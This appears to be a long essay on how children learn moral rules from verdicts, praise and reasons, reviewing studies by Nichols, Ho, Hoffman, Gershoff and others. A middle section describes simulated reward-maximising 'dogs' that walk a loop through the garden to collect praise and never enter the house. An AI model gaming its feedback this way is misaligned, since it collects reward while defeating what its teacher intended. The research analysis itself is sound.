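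If the examples come at random from the kinds of act that the rule forbids, the chance of getting any particular kind is 1/2 under the narrow rule and 1/6 under the broad one. For three examples:

- narrow rule: (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 1/8
- broad rule: (1/6)<sup>3</sup> = 1/216

The examples are therefore 27 times as probable under the narrow rule. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, the narrow one now has a probability of 27/28, or about 0.96. If she first thought the broad rule nine times as likely, the odds are now 27 to 9 in favour of the narrow one, a probability of 0.75. One more example of the same sort would raise that to 0.90. She has inferred, without being told, that she may let other people break their promises, because the subject never came up in the examples.

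### Where the examples come from

All this assumes that the examples are drawn from what the rule forbids, as they might be if her father had chosen them to illustrate it. But most praise and blame is a reaction to whatever the child happens to do. If the girl breaks three promises, her father will say "bad" three times under either the narrow rule or the broad one. The verdicts have a probability of 1 under both rules, so the odds between the rules stay the same however many promises she breaks.

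She can still find out which rule he holds, but she needs a different kind of evidence. If her brother forgets a promise while she looks on, and her father scolds only him, that counts against the broad rule. If nobody else in the house ever breaks a promise, she learns nothing from her father's silence. And if she wrongly believes he is picking examples for her benefit, she will become more and more confident in the narrow rule for no good reason.

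### One violation, and what people expect of rules

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues took the size principle from research on how people learn words and applied it to morality. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example of somebody intentionally causing an outcome was enough for people to infer that the rule was "act-based", meaning that it forbade producing the outcome but not merely allowing it.

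That is faster than the size principle alone would suggest. In the promise example, a single violation gives odds of just 3 to 1. So the participants probably leaned towards act-based rules before they saw any evidence, which seems to support the nativists.

Ayars and Nichols thought that people might have learned this leaning too. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect the next bag to hold only one colour, without knowing which. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such an expectation an overhypothesis. Most of the rules that people meet are act-based, so they could come to expect the next rule to be act-based. If this expectation favoured an act-based rule by 9 to 1, and one violation favoured it by a further 3 to 1, the combined odds would be 27 to 1. A learner without the expectation would need three such violations to be as sure.

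To test the idea, the two researchers tried to change what people expected. Participants in the first study learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one, and then saw a new rule. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In the second study, three such rules had more effect than one. The third study used laws, and people who had read about ones that applied even to accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

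So a handful of examples can shift the expectation, at least in adults. The expectation could still be inborn, since an inborn leaning could be just as easy to revise, and Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might have acquired it from experience. But the finding does weaken the nativist argument, because a learner who jumps to a narrow rule after one example may be drawing on hundreds of rules learned earlier.

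### Hibbles, Glerks and ribbons

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly, with a rule about clothing. They asked 480 adults to imagine an island of about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the island had two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35% of each wore a ribbon. A video highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one of these peoples, and labelled each "This is against the rule". Participants then judged whether others were breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the other people and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg.

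The size principle implies that four offenders from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule applied to everybody. Participants responded to this, applying the rule only to the offenders' group in 54% of the trials that the researchers could interpret when that group made up 20% of the island's population. The figure was 45% when the group made up half the population and 43% when it made up 80%. It dropped to 19% on an island with only one group.

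The fall from 54% to 43% is in the right direction, but it is much smaller than the arithmetic calls for. If the rule covers everybody, the chance that all four offenders come from a particular fifth of the population is (1/5)<sup>4</sup>, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 625 to 1. For a group that makes up 80% of the island, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1. Partington and colleagues compared participants with an unbiased statistical learner and found that people applied the rule to everybody more often than the evidence warranted. But a general leaning towards inclusive rules can't fully explain the small effect, because if everybody had the same leaning, there would still be a large gap between the two islands. Perhaps different participants started from very different assumptions, or perhaps many of them didn't give much thought to the crowd.

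The researchers also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight used the proportions, but those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everybody regardless of the proportions. This is a problem for a theory of how children first learn rules, because they already know many by age five. The younger children may be able to use proportions but not have done so in this task, since even three- and four-year-olds who see somebody pick blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles infer that the person likes blue flowers.

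### Acts that nobody has mentioned

A child will never hear a verdict on most of the things she could do. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules*, suggest that she could assume an action is allowed unless someone has forbidden it, or that it is forbidden unless someone has allowed it.

Which one people choose depends on whether the teacher states permissions or prohibitions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall and colleagues (2023), who include the nativist Mikhail and the empiricist Nichols, replicated an earlier experiment about mice on a farm with four barns. Forty adults read that the mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and forty others read that the mice must not visit them. Both groups rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the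 two prohibitions.

Neither pair of rules mentions the green barn. The answers make sense if the teacher knows the rules and states the ones worth stating. A teacher who says that two barns are allowed presumably does so because barns are generally off limits. If people treat verdicts the same way, a father who only says "bad" teaches his daughter that she is free to do anything else, while one who only says "good" may make her wary of whatever he hasn't praised.

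In the children's version, with data from 103 four- to six-year-olds, older children were more likely than younger ones to infer from two prohibitions that the green barn was fine. But when the rules listed barns that the mice had to visit, children and adults drew opposite conclusions about the remaining barn.

### Who supplies the candidate rules?

Nativists have a good reply. The girl's calculation began with two candidate rules, and the statistics don't explain how she came to consider those two. To consider them, she needs to understand what an agent is, what it means to intend or cause something, and what it means for an act to be wrong. Nichols admits that his theory assumes that learners already have such concepts.

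The problem gets worse if she considers more candidates. Suppose all three promises she broke were about books, and she broke each one by forgetting it. A rule that forbids only forgetting promises about books makes the examples certain, so it beats "don't break your promises" by 8 to 1. The size principle always favours the smallest rule that fits, and the smallest rule forbids only what has already happened. To avoid this, the learner must leave such rules off the list or start out thinking them very unlikely, because the principle can't do either.

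An empiricist can answer that most of the required concepts aren't specifically moral. Infants use some of them before anyone has taught them a rule. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which nine- and twelve-month-olds expected a moving figure to change its route to a goal when an obstacle disappeared. Partington and colleagues add that the groups a child already recognises can supply candidates for whom a rule covers, such as "only Glerks" and "everyone". Nichols needs many of the learner's starting concepts to be non-moral, and this reply supports that. But it doesn't explain where the idea of wrongness comes from, and some of the other concepts may well be innate. The disagreement is then about how many of the starting concepts are specifically moral.

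Critics also object that showing how children could learn morality from evidence doesn't show that they do. Nativists claim only that such learning is improbable given how moral development goes, not that it is impossible, and experiments in which adults learn about ribbons don't show how toddlers learn. Children also eventually learn much more than who may wear what, including how to understand self-defence, honest mistakes, provocation, negligence and the duty to rescue. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or unintended, like unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The size principle allows for learning such rules if the child gets examples of them, but a complete theory would have to show that she does.

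### Praise as reward, praise as message

Nichols doubts that praise and blame teach children many rules by reinforcement. He says parents can simply tell children the rule, and only "a sadistic parent" would use reinforcement instead. May thinks instruction and reinforcement both play a part. Parents say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions, and a child might learn that white lies are an exception by noticing that nobody gets punished for them.

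This contrast assumes that a smile or a scolding works like a sweet or an electric shock. Ho and colleagues argue that people usually treat praise and blame much more as information about which acts are worth doing than as a pleasure to seek or a pain to avoid.

The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens when the teacher stops responding. Under the updating rule, the girl's aversion to breaking promises faded once her father lost interest. If "bad" is a message, his silence is the absence of a message rather than a reward of 0, so her stored value stays at −0.488. Byrnes explained the same persistence by an imagined audience that keeps supplying rewards. Ho and colleagues' explanation doesn't require an imagined audience, although they accept that the value will eventually fade if the child never discovers any benefit in what she was taught.

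A message can also teach more than a reward. One of their examples is a toddler who climbs on to a chair to get on to the kitchen counter and grab something shiny, which his mother knows is a knife. She scolds him while he is still on the chair. If the scolding is just a punishment, he learns to dislike climbing on that chair. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he can work out that she objects to the whole plan, including the two steps he hasn't reached yet. He can also rule out the refrigerator as the reason, because it was just as close by but had no part in his plan.

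Finally, a child may come to care about the same things as her teacher. A father who praises his daughter for sharing toys might mean that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends. Or he might hope she will come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. If she does, she no longer needs his approval or any other benefit to share, and she may look for ways to share that he never praised.

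### How to earn praise by going in circles

Treating praise as a reward has a stranger consequence when a task takes several steps. Suppose a dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The owner wants the dog to follow the path into the house.

Suppose she gives 0.5 in praise for each correct step, 0.5 for leaving the garden, −0.5 for each step into or through the garden, and a treat worth 1 at the house. Going straight home earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The dog could also go up, up and right, then down into the garden, down again, and left to where it began. That earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the dog can then repeat the loop. If a day lasts ten steps, one loop followed by the walk home earns 3.5. If the day ends only when the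 dog enters the house, a dog that cares enough about future rewards should never go in.

Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could prevent it by taking away on the way back exactly what she gave on the way out, so that every loop adds up to zero. That would require her to keep track of every step the dog might take. She could instead reward the dog only for reaching the house, but then it gets no help along the way. The problem also disappears if the dog cares only about its next reward, but then it can't plan.

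A learner that reads praise as information isn't tempted by the loop. For it, "good dog" means that the step just taken was the right one from that tile. In the version that Ho and his co-authors later programmed, the learner considers every complete set of instructions for getting about the square, with one move for each tile other than the house. Three tiles offer two moves, four offer three and one offers four, which makes 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup> × 4 = 2,592 possible sets. After each response the learner updates its beliefs:

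P(instructions | feedback) ∝ P(instructions) × P(feedback | instructions)

Praise for going up from the first tile makes all the sets that have "up" for that tile more probable. The learner would gain nothing by walking round again for more praise, because its aim is to do what the teacher considers right, not to collect praise. It does need to have that aim, and the programmers gave it one.

### People who train dogs that don't exist

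Ho, Littman and colleagues put cartoon dogs on those nine tiles to find out which kind of learner people expect (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 2015). Thirty-nine participants watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

Thirty-six of the 39 participants gave responses that added up to a net reward for the six-step loop through the garden, 1.20 on average. About nine in ten thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing, so most did expect a dog to put up with scolding for the sake of praise. Only one participant's responses suited a learner that tries to maximise its rewards.

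Teachers might still correct themselves as training goes on. In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days", believing that they were causing its improvement, which was in fact programmed in advance. When the dog walked the loop on the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward, and the average across the group was 0.67. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it took the loop. By then the average was 0.19, not reliably different from zero. So teachers do reduce their praise, but slowly, and they were still rewarding the individual correct steps at the end.

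The most informative experiments used dogs that learned from the feedback. In the first, 180 people each trained a dog for ten days, with at most ten steps a day. Each dog ran one of six learning programs. Four were designed to maximise reward, two by model-free and two by model-based learning, and the other two treated the feedback as information. Participants taught every kind of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as information regularly went into the house. The others tended to stay outside and collect praise. The model-based dogs did worse than the model-free ones, presumably because they were better at finding ways to get rewarded.

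The reward-maximisers could be taught with a different method. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house, and mildly punished going backwards or into the garden, trained all six programs. The human teachers didn't switch to that method. They gave the looping dogs no less praise for the intermediate steps, and gave the model-based dogs slightly more than the model-free ones. A second experiment with 180 new participants, in which the dogs never moved at random, had much the same result.

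Praise can be ambiguous even when the learner treats it as a message. In the 2019 analysis of the first dog experiment, 15 of the 39 teachers rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 mostly rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. The first group meant something like "right move", and the second something like "right place". Reading feedback as communication therefore doesn't remove underdetermination, because the learner must also work out what this particular teacher means.

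### Do pupils read it that way?

These experiments are about teachers, who could be wrong about their pupils. Ho and colleagues said in 2017 that researchers had rarely tested whether children process praise as a message, and that most of the evidence came from imitation and other kinds of learning. Some evidence suggests that the effects of praise last. After an adult praised or scolded boys aged eight to eleven for giving their winnings to an unknown child, the boys still acted accordingly two weeks later. Children praised for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it after three months. But so were children who got stickers, which seem much more like a plain reward. Perhaps the stickers carried a message too, or the children just came to like the vegetable.

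Harmless punishments are a better test, because a learner that only maximises reward has no reason to care about them. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicated something, and in some situations preferred it. They also expected a punishment to teach more when its point was easier to guess. Again, these findings are about expectations, not measured learning. Still, a father who says "bad" is using this kind of punishment, and the practice would probably not be so common if it never worked.

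A parent's tone of voice may also help. In *Vocal tones influence young children's responses to prohibitions*, Audun Dahl and Amy Tran (2016) studied how children respond to the tone in which an adult forbids something. Older infants complied more than younger ones when the adult used a tone that people use about hurting others, but not when the adult used one that people use about inconvenience. Most preschoolers could guess that a stern voice was a response to somebody getting hurt and a cheerful one to a nuisance. From such a tone, a child can learn roughly what kind of wrong she has done, as well as that she has done wrong. This gives her the start of a reason, though a parent can explain much more in a sentence.

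### What "bad" means to whom

Two learners who hear "bad" after each of three broken promises can learn different things. One follows the updating rule and ends up with a value of −0.488 for breaking promises. The other treats the three cases as examples her father chose, considers the narrow rule and the broad one, and gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.96. Only the second learner now has an opinion about whether to remind her brother of his promises.

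The difference arises because the second learner assumed that her father was applying a rule, that it was one of a few she could think of, that he knew it, and that he had picked his examples to show it to her. Each assumption can be false. If he says "bad" because he has slept poorly, the first learner picks up a mild aversion that will probably fade, but the second may work out a principle that he never held. A reason from him, even a short one, would be the quickest way to correct her mistake.

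## Do children need to be told why?

On the rainy Friday, the girl's father could have said more than "bad". He could have said, "She was counting on that book, and now she can't study." The American psychologist Martin Hoffman argued for decades that remarks like this do more than any other kind of discipline to give children a conscience. In a 1967 study with Herbert Saltzstein, he sorted what parents do after a misdeed into three kinds, and researchers still use his names for them:

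- Power assertion: the parent smacks or threatens the child, takes away something she likes, or simply makes her stop.
- Love withdrawal: the parent ignores her, refuses to speak to her, or says he doesn't like her when she behaves like that.
- Inductive discipline, or induction: the parent explains what the act did to somebody else.

Power assertion and love withdrawal amount to telling a child that an act was wrong and adding a penalty. Induction gives the child reasons, but only reasons about how people feel. It leaves out reasons such as "You gave your word," which don't depend on anyone's feelings.

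### From a telling-off to a conscience

In *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), his fullest account of the theory, Hoffman argued that a parent must first get the child's attention. If a father mumbles his explanation from behind a newspaper, his daughter goes on watching her film. If he shouts, she gets frightened or angry and thinks about herself. He therefore needs to apply some pressure, and Hoffman accepted that most discipline mixes explanation with a little power assertion and love withdrawal.

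Once she is listening, the father's words turn her attention to her friend. She pictures her friend without the book and feels some of the same distress. Because she also understands that she caused it, her empathy becomes guilt. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* gives this "empathy-based guilt" as Hoffman's reason for thinking that induction makes children more helpful than power assertion or love withdrawal does.

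Hoffman thought that in the last step children forget who gave them a moral explanation but remember the explanation itself, just as most people know that Paris is the capital of France but not who told them. After dozens of such episodes, the girl forgets the scenes and her father's part in them, but she remembers what he explained and still feels the guilt. The next time she feels like staying at home, "she's counting on me" comes to her as her own thought. On Hoffman's theory she then feels bad for her friend, whereas under conditioning theories of conscience she would fear punishment.

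That last step is hard to check, because a child who has forgotten where a thought came from can't report forgetting it. The earlier steps are easier to test. If Hoffman is right, parents who explain more should have more empathic children, and more empathic children should treat other people better.

### How parents discipline, and how their children behave

Julie Krevans and John Gibbs tested both predictions in 1996 with 78 American children in early adolescence, along with their mothers and teachers. Children whose parents relied more on induction and less on power assertion were more empathic and more prosocial (inclined to help, share and comfort). Empathy also accounted statistically for the link between induction and prosocial behaviour. But expressing disappointment, as in "I expected better of you", seemed to matter more than any other part of the parents' discipline, although Hoffman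 had not emphasised it.

*Parental Discipline, Child Inhibitory Control and Prosocial Behaviors*, a later Canadian study of 301 children aged four, six and eight, found a similar pattern in younger children. Induction and disappointment were both linked to more sympathy, which was in turn linked to more prosocial behaviour, though disappointment had no such link among the four-year-olds. The data came from the children's caregivers, which is a weakness, because a mother who thinks of herself as patient and reasonable may also think well of her child.

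The evidence on smacking is much larger than these two studies of explaining. Gershoff's *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences* (2002) combined 88 studies with 36,309 participants. She measured each association by d, the difference in average score between children who got more physical punishment and those who got less, in standard deviations. For immediate compliance, d was 1.13. If scores follow a bell curve, about 87% of the children punished more would comply more than the average child punished less. For moral internalisation, d was −0.33, so about 63% of the children punished more would score below the average for those punished less. Gershoff took her definition of internalisation, "taking over the values and attitudes of society as one's own", from the psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow. The studies measured it by whether children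 obeyed a rule when alone, felt guilty after misbehaving, or made amends to someone they had hurt.

The figure for compliance is much shakier than it looks. It rests on five studies with 170 participants in all, and two of the five found slightly less compliance after physical punishment. The internalisation figure comes from 15 studies and 2,285 participants, and 13 of the studies agreed on the direction. (One of the two exceptions, a diary study of three-year-olds, had a d of 4.44 in favour of punishment, which is a reminder of how much these results depend on what researchers count as internalisation.)

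However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. A parent can smack a child and explain why, or do neither. Gershoff mentions that physical punishment may fail because it doesn't teach children the reasons for behaving well, but also because it may frighten them, damage their relationship with the parent, or teach them not to get caught.

The evidence on explanation is mixed, especially for the youngest children. *Disciplining young children* (1995), a review for paediatricians, concluded that explanations and instructions usually fail to change young children's problem behaviour. PsyPost's *Punishing a child is effective — if done correctly* (2015) describes research in which 102 mothers recalled how they had disciplined their toddlers. Reasoning worked fairly well straight away against whining and attempts to negotiate, but poorly against hitting and defiance. Two months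 later, however, reasoning seemed to have worked best for the toddlers who hit and defied their mothers.

The University of Michigan's *Explaining to your child why behavior is wrong may not always work* reports a 2021 analysis of nearly 216,000 families in 62 countries. Children whose parents reasoned with them got on better with other children, but the results for non-violent discipline overall, which included taking away privileges, were mixed. The data came from household surveys by the United Nations Children's Fund, in which respondents answered yes or no to whether anyone in the home had explained to the child why something was wrong. These answers don't show how good or how long the explanation was.

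### Alone with a forbidden toy

Studies of families can't show whether giving children a reason changes their behaviour, because parents who explain also differ from other parents in many other ways. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists avoided this problem by assigning children at random to hear a reason or not. An adult would forbid or punish touching an attractive toy, leave the child alone with it, and watch through a one-way mirror.

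Ross Parke's 1969 experiment tested 80 boys in their first two years of American elementary school. Each boy chose between toys, and a buzzer sounded when he picked an attractive one. Parke varied how loud the buzzer was, whether it sounded as the boy reached for the toy or after he had picked it up, and how friendly the adult had been beforehand. He also varied how much the adult explained. The adult told some boys little more than that they shouldn't touch certain toys. Other boys were also told that the toys might break or wear out, and that the adult had no others like them.

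Boys who had heard the reason touched the toys less. Among boys who had not heard it, the loud buzzer worked better than the soft one, and the early buzzer better than the late one. Loudness and timing mattered much less among those who had. A conditioning theorist would expect timing to matter, because a buzzer that sounds as a boy reaches for a toy attaches fear to the start of the act, while a late one attaches fear to something he has already enjoyed. But a boy who knows what the buzzer was for can connect it to the right act, even if it came a few seconds late.

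How much a reason helps depends on the child's age and on the reason. Cheyne (1971), in *Some parameters of punishment affecting resistance to deviation and generalization*, examined whether children obeyed a prohibition and whether it carried over to other toys. In related work, Cheyne found that third-graders, who are about eight, held back more when "you should not play with that toy" came with the reason that it belonged to somebody else. Adding this reason made little difference to kindergartners. Parke later reported that three-year-olds responded better to "it might break" than to "it belongs to another child", whereas the two worked about equally well for five-year-olds. A three-year-old can picture a broken toy more easily than understand ownership. Joseph LaVoie (1974) compared children aged seven, nine and eleven. A reason about what might happen to the toy worked about equally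 well at each age, but telling children that it was wrong to want to play with the toy worked better with the older ones.

The effect can also outlast the session. Roberta Leizer and Ronald Rogers (1974) compared boys who received a verbal punishment with boys who heard an explanation. They tested some immediately and others about two weeks later, and explanation worked better at both times. But a prohibition can last without a reason. In *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability*, ninety boys watched a film of another child resisting forbidden toys. They touched the toys less than boys who had seen no film, and the difference remained a week later.

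These experiments are the best evidence that giving reasons changes what children do. It is less clear that the children obeyed *because* of the reasons. Toner, in *Punitive and non-punitive discipline and subsequent rule-following in young children* (1986), notes that a punished child may learn only when punishment is likely. Rats that get shocks for pressing a lever press it less during those sessions, and often press it more than ever once the shocks stop. A child who hears only a buzzer can't tell whether the rule still holds after the adult leaves, but a child who is told the toy might break can, because the toy is just as fragile when nobody is watching. The boys may also have obeyed because the longer speech showed them that the adult cared about the toys. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to remove the reason, for instance by saying that the toy turns out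 to be unbreakable. A boy who had learned a rule would still leave the toy alone, while a boy who had been acting on the reason would ask if he could play with it now.

### "That hurt him" and "we don't do that here"

Steven Byrnes's theory of approval did not explain how a girl could learn that lying is wrong but skinny jeans are merely embarrassing, if disapproval teaches her to avoid both. The psychologists Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana offer an answer in what they call social domain theory. They distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, from conventions, which keep a group running smoothly, like rules about what to wear or where to hang coats. People respond differently when someone breaks each kind of rule, and children could learn the difference from those responses.

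In 1978 Nucci and Turiel reported how children and teachers in American preschools reacted to misbehaviour. When one child hit another or took her toy, both children and teachers reacted, mostly by talking about the injury or the loss. When a child broke a convention, such as by eating her snack standing up, the other children rarely reacted. Teachers did, and talked about rules, tidiness and good order.

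Suppose a girl hits a boy and later drops her coat on the floor, and the teacher says "bad" both times. The girl can't tell from that word how the two acts differ. But if the boy also cries and the teacher says "that hurt him", and says only "that's not where coats go" about the coat, she can work out what would happen in cases that haven't come up. For example, if the school dropped both rules, there would be no reason to object to a coat on the floor, but hitting the boy would still make him cry.

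In Smetana's interviews, children as young as about three tended to say that hitting would be wrong even at a school with no rule against it, but that breaking a convention would be all right if no rule forbade it. In 1985 she described misdeeds with made-up names to preschoolers, so that they couldn't rely on verdicts they had already heard. They treated a misdeed like a moral offence when it made another child cry, and like a breach of convention when it only broke a teacher's rule. So a few words about what is wrong with an act are enough for a child to classify it correctly, at least if she already distinguishes moral offences from breaches of convention.

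This doesn't show that adults' explanations gave her the categories. Turiel thinks that children construct the distinction from their own experience, and a child who has been hit knows that it hurts before anybody explains it. The boy's tears are also outcome feedback rather than instruction. Lumen Learning's *Influences on Moral Development* describes the domain theorists' view as a compromise, in which children actively draw the distinction but base it partly on how parents, teachers and peers respond. Testing how much those responses matter would require raising children with adults who swapped the explanations, talking about feelings when coats were on the floor and about school rules when somebody got hurt.

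People also draw the line in different places. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but harmed nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many, especially poorer people, thought these acts were wrong whatever the local custom, which is how domain theorists expect people to treat harm. Smetana et al. (2014) describe a third, personal domain, which includes choosing one's friends and hobbies. Children think adults have no legitimate authority there, although what belongs in it may vary between cultures. If a father calls his daughter's choice of friend "bad", she may therefore learn that he disapproves without learning anything about friendship.

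### A nice thing to do, or a nice person?

Most of this research concerns misbehaviour, but Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) studied responses to good behaviour. Children of about eight won marbles in a game and, with some prompting, gave part of their winnings to poor children. The experimenter told some of them that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and others that they must be the kind of person who likes to help people. A comparison group heard neither.

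In the same situation, praise for the act and praise for character both encouraged the children to give. When they could help in other ways, including by collecting craft materials for children in hospital some weeks later, those who had been told they were helpful people did more. Neither kind of praise carried over to other ways of helping among children of about five, but both did among ten-year-olds, possibly because older children conclude for themselves that they are helpful.

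Neither remark explained *why* it is good to share marbles. Both included the idea of helping, but they differed in whether the child attached that idea to the act or to herself. A girl who thinks "I'm a helpful person" has an expectation that also applies to pencils, hospitals and neighbours, while one who thinks "giving marbles away is good" has learned only about marbles. In the terms of the previous section, praise for character suggests a broader rule than praise for the act. This may also help to explain the results on disappointment, since "I expected better of you" implies that the child is normally better than that.

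Feedback about character can make it harder for children to cope when things go wrong. Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck (1999) had kindergartners act out stories in which a teacher praised or criticised either the child as a person or what she had done. After a later setback, the children who had received feedback about themselves rated themselves lower and were less inclined to keep trying. A girl who keeps promises because she thinks of herself as reliable may find it harder to recover from breaking one than a girl who keeps them because she thinks people should.

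### Who is disciplining whom?

Difficult children may drive their parents to harsher discipline, and children who listen are easier to reason with, so the correlations between discipline and behaviour may not show that discipline shapes behaviour. In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney tested this by having mothers of boys with conduct disorder, and mothers of other boys, each spend time with boys of both kinds. Both groups of mothers gave more orders and more negative responses to the boys with conduct disorder. The boys' behaviour depended much less on which kind of mother they were with.

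Studies that compare families will make almost any remedy look harmful, because parents use remedies when there is a problem. Seeing a child psychologist, for example, probably goes with bad behaviour. Researchers can reduce this bias by following children over time and allowing for how they behaved at the start. Ferguson (2012) did this in a meta-analysis of long-term studies of physical punishment, warning that the simple correlations in earlier reviews may have inflated its effects. The simple correlations he found were small but not trivial. Once he allowed for the children's earlier behaviour, they shrank to about 0.10 or less, and he concluded that physical punishment had minimal impact.

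Genes complicate matters further. A calm father may explain more and also pass on genes that make his daughter calm, so she might have turned out considerate even if he had explained nothing. Children's own genes also influence how parents treat them. Reut Avinun and Ariel Knafo (2014) pooled twin studies and estimated that genetic differences between children account for about 23% of the variation in the parenting they receive.

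Randomised trials avoid both problems. In the Netherlands, Jantien van Zeijl and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 237 families with unruly toddlers to a home-visiting programme or a comparison group. The programme taught mothers to explain their prohibitions and show empathy with the child. Mothers in the programme disciplined their children more sensitively, but the children's overactive behaviour improved mainly in families under more strain. Because the programme also covered praise and time-outs, the trial is better evidence for the whole package than for explanation in particular.

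The same discipline also affects different children differently. Grazyna Kochanska found that gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers but made little difference to fearless ones, for whom a warm and secure relationship with the mother mattered more. The effects also vary with culture. Jennifer Lansford and colleagues (2005) studied families in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Children whose mothers used more physical discipline were more aggressive and anxious, but the link was weaker where such discipline was common. Children there may see a smack as something mothers normally do, rather than as a sign that their own mother has lost her temper with them. In *Discipline and Punishment in Child Development* (2022), Lansford writes that discipline affects children partly through their perceptions of their parents' love.

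### Hearing the reason and accepting it

In 1994 Grusec and Goodnow offered an explanation for these uneven results. They argued that to adopt a parent's value, a child must perceive the message accurately and accept it. A clear reason at her level helps her perceive it, which may be why ownership meant little to the younger children in the toy experiments. But a girl can understand that her friend was counting on the book and still reject her father's point because he breaks promises himself, seems unfair to her, or has made the same point many times before.

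Acceptance also depends on whether the reason suits the offence. When Nucci (1984) asked schoolchildren to rate teachers' responses to misbehaviour, they preferred teachers who talked about harm after a child had hurt somebody and about rules or order after a breach of convention. "How would you feel if everyone left their coats on the floor?" is a weak reason to children because it appeals to feelings when the offence is a breach of convention. Charles Helwig and colleagues (2014) found that children in both China and Canada thought better of induction than of shaming or love withdrawal, so the preference for explanation isn't only a Western one.

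A penalty can itself indicate the reason. If the girl returns a book late and her father stops her borrowing books for a week, the penalty has an obvious connection to what she did that a ban on video games would lack. Florida Tech describes research in which such "logical consequences" were associated with more compliance and independence in teenagers than mild but unrelated punishments were.

Hoffman's theory is consistent with this, since he also thought that anger gets in the way of the message. But Grusec and Goodnow's point changes the purpose of an explanation. If the child has to accept the message, a reason gives her grounds to disagree, which a bare verdict doesn't. She may answer that her friend had said Monday would do. If she is right, her father ought to change his mind, and a parent who only wants obedience will probably regret having explained.

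### Behaving well and thinking well

A boy who leaves a fragile toy alone may have learned only "don't touch that one", which is what the adult wanted, without weighing any reasons. Most of the evidence on discipline similarly concerns whether children leave things alone, help, make amends or feel guilty. A child can do all of these without being able to handle a case where two considerations conflict.

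Less evidence exists on how children reason, and the findings only partly agree. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook excerpt, reports that children of punitive parents tend to show less mature moral reasoning. *Prosocial development* (1983), which followed children from preschool into the early school years, also found that those with less punitive and authoritarian mothers reasoned at a higher level about helping others. But the role of supportive mothering seemed to change with age. According to *Themes and Theories Revisited*, children whose mothers relied on power assertion tended to think about what an act would get them rather than how it would affect a relationship. This finding is closer to Hoffman's idea because it concerns which considerations a child notices.

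A dissertation by Gutkin goes against the simplest version of the idea, that children copy the considerations their parents respond to. It dealt with a question that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made famous: is a child who breaks a lot of cups by accident naughtier than one who breaks a single cup while stealing jam? Younger children often judge by the damage, and older ones by the intention. Gutkin found little relation between how much attention mothers paid to intentions and how much their children did. But the more the mothers said they would punish, the less their children judged by intentions.

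*Authority and moral reasons* also found that children of permissive parents, who enforce few rules, were the ones who tended to expect adults to justify a rule by its consequences for other people. Perhaps parents who seldom insist on a rule have to persuade their children instead.

Conversation may improve children's moral reasoning more than explanation does. Lawrence Walker and John Taylor (1991) recorded parents and children discussing moral dilemmas, then measured the children's moral reasoning again two years later. It had advanced most when parents asked for the child's opinion, checked that they had understood it, and offered somewhat more advanced reasoning of their own in a supportive way. Children whose parents lectured them or attacked their views advanced less, even though some of those parents gave plenty of reasons.

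Patrick Leman and Ylva Björnberg (2010) asked children what should happen to a child who had broken a window. Some of them talked the case over with another child. Macmillan's *Benefits of Time and Talking* reports that most children at first became even keener on punishment but later favoured repairing the damage, though no adult had told them that repair was the better answer. Only those who had talked about the window also favoured repair in stories they hadn't heard before.

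## What do neural networks learn from moral verdicts alone?

No child learns morality from verdicts alone. A child also sees someone cry or a parent frown, and argues with other children about what happened. A researcher who trains a neural network can choose exactly what it learns from, and some of the first moral networks received only a description of an act and a number meaning "right" or "wrong". Some philosophers took an interest in these networks because they suspected that people's own moral knowledge works in much the same way.

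### Prototypes and rules

In *Rules*, Paul Churchland argues that people mainly learn prototypes, which are typical situations the brain has come to recognise. Suppose an eight-year-old sees Johnny slip a banana out of Michael's lunch bag. She recognises a theft, expects a noisy quarrel and tells Johnny off, all within about a second and without consulting a rule. If she then learns that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, the scene suddenly looks different to her, because she had used the wrong prototype.

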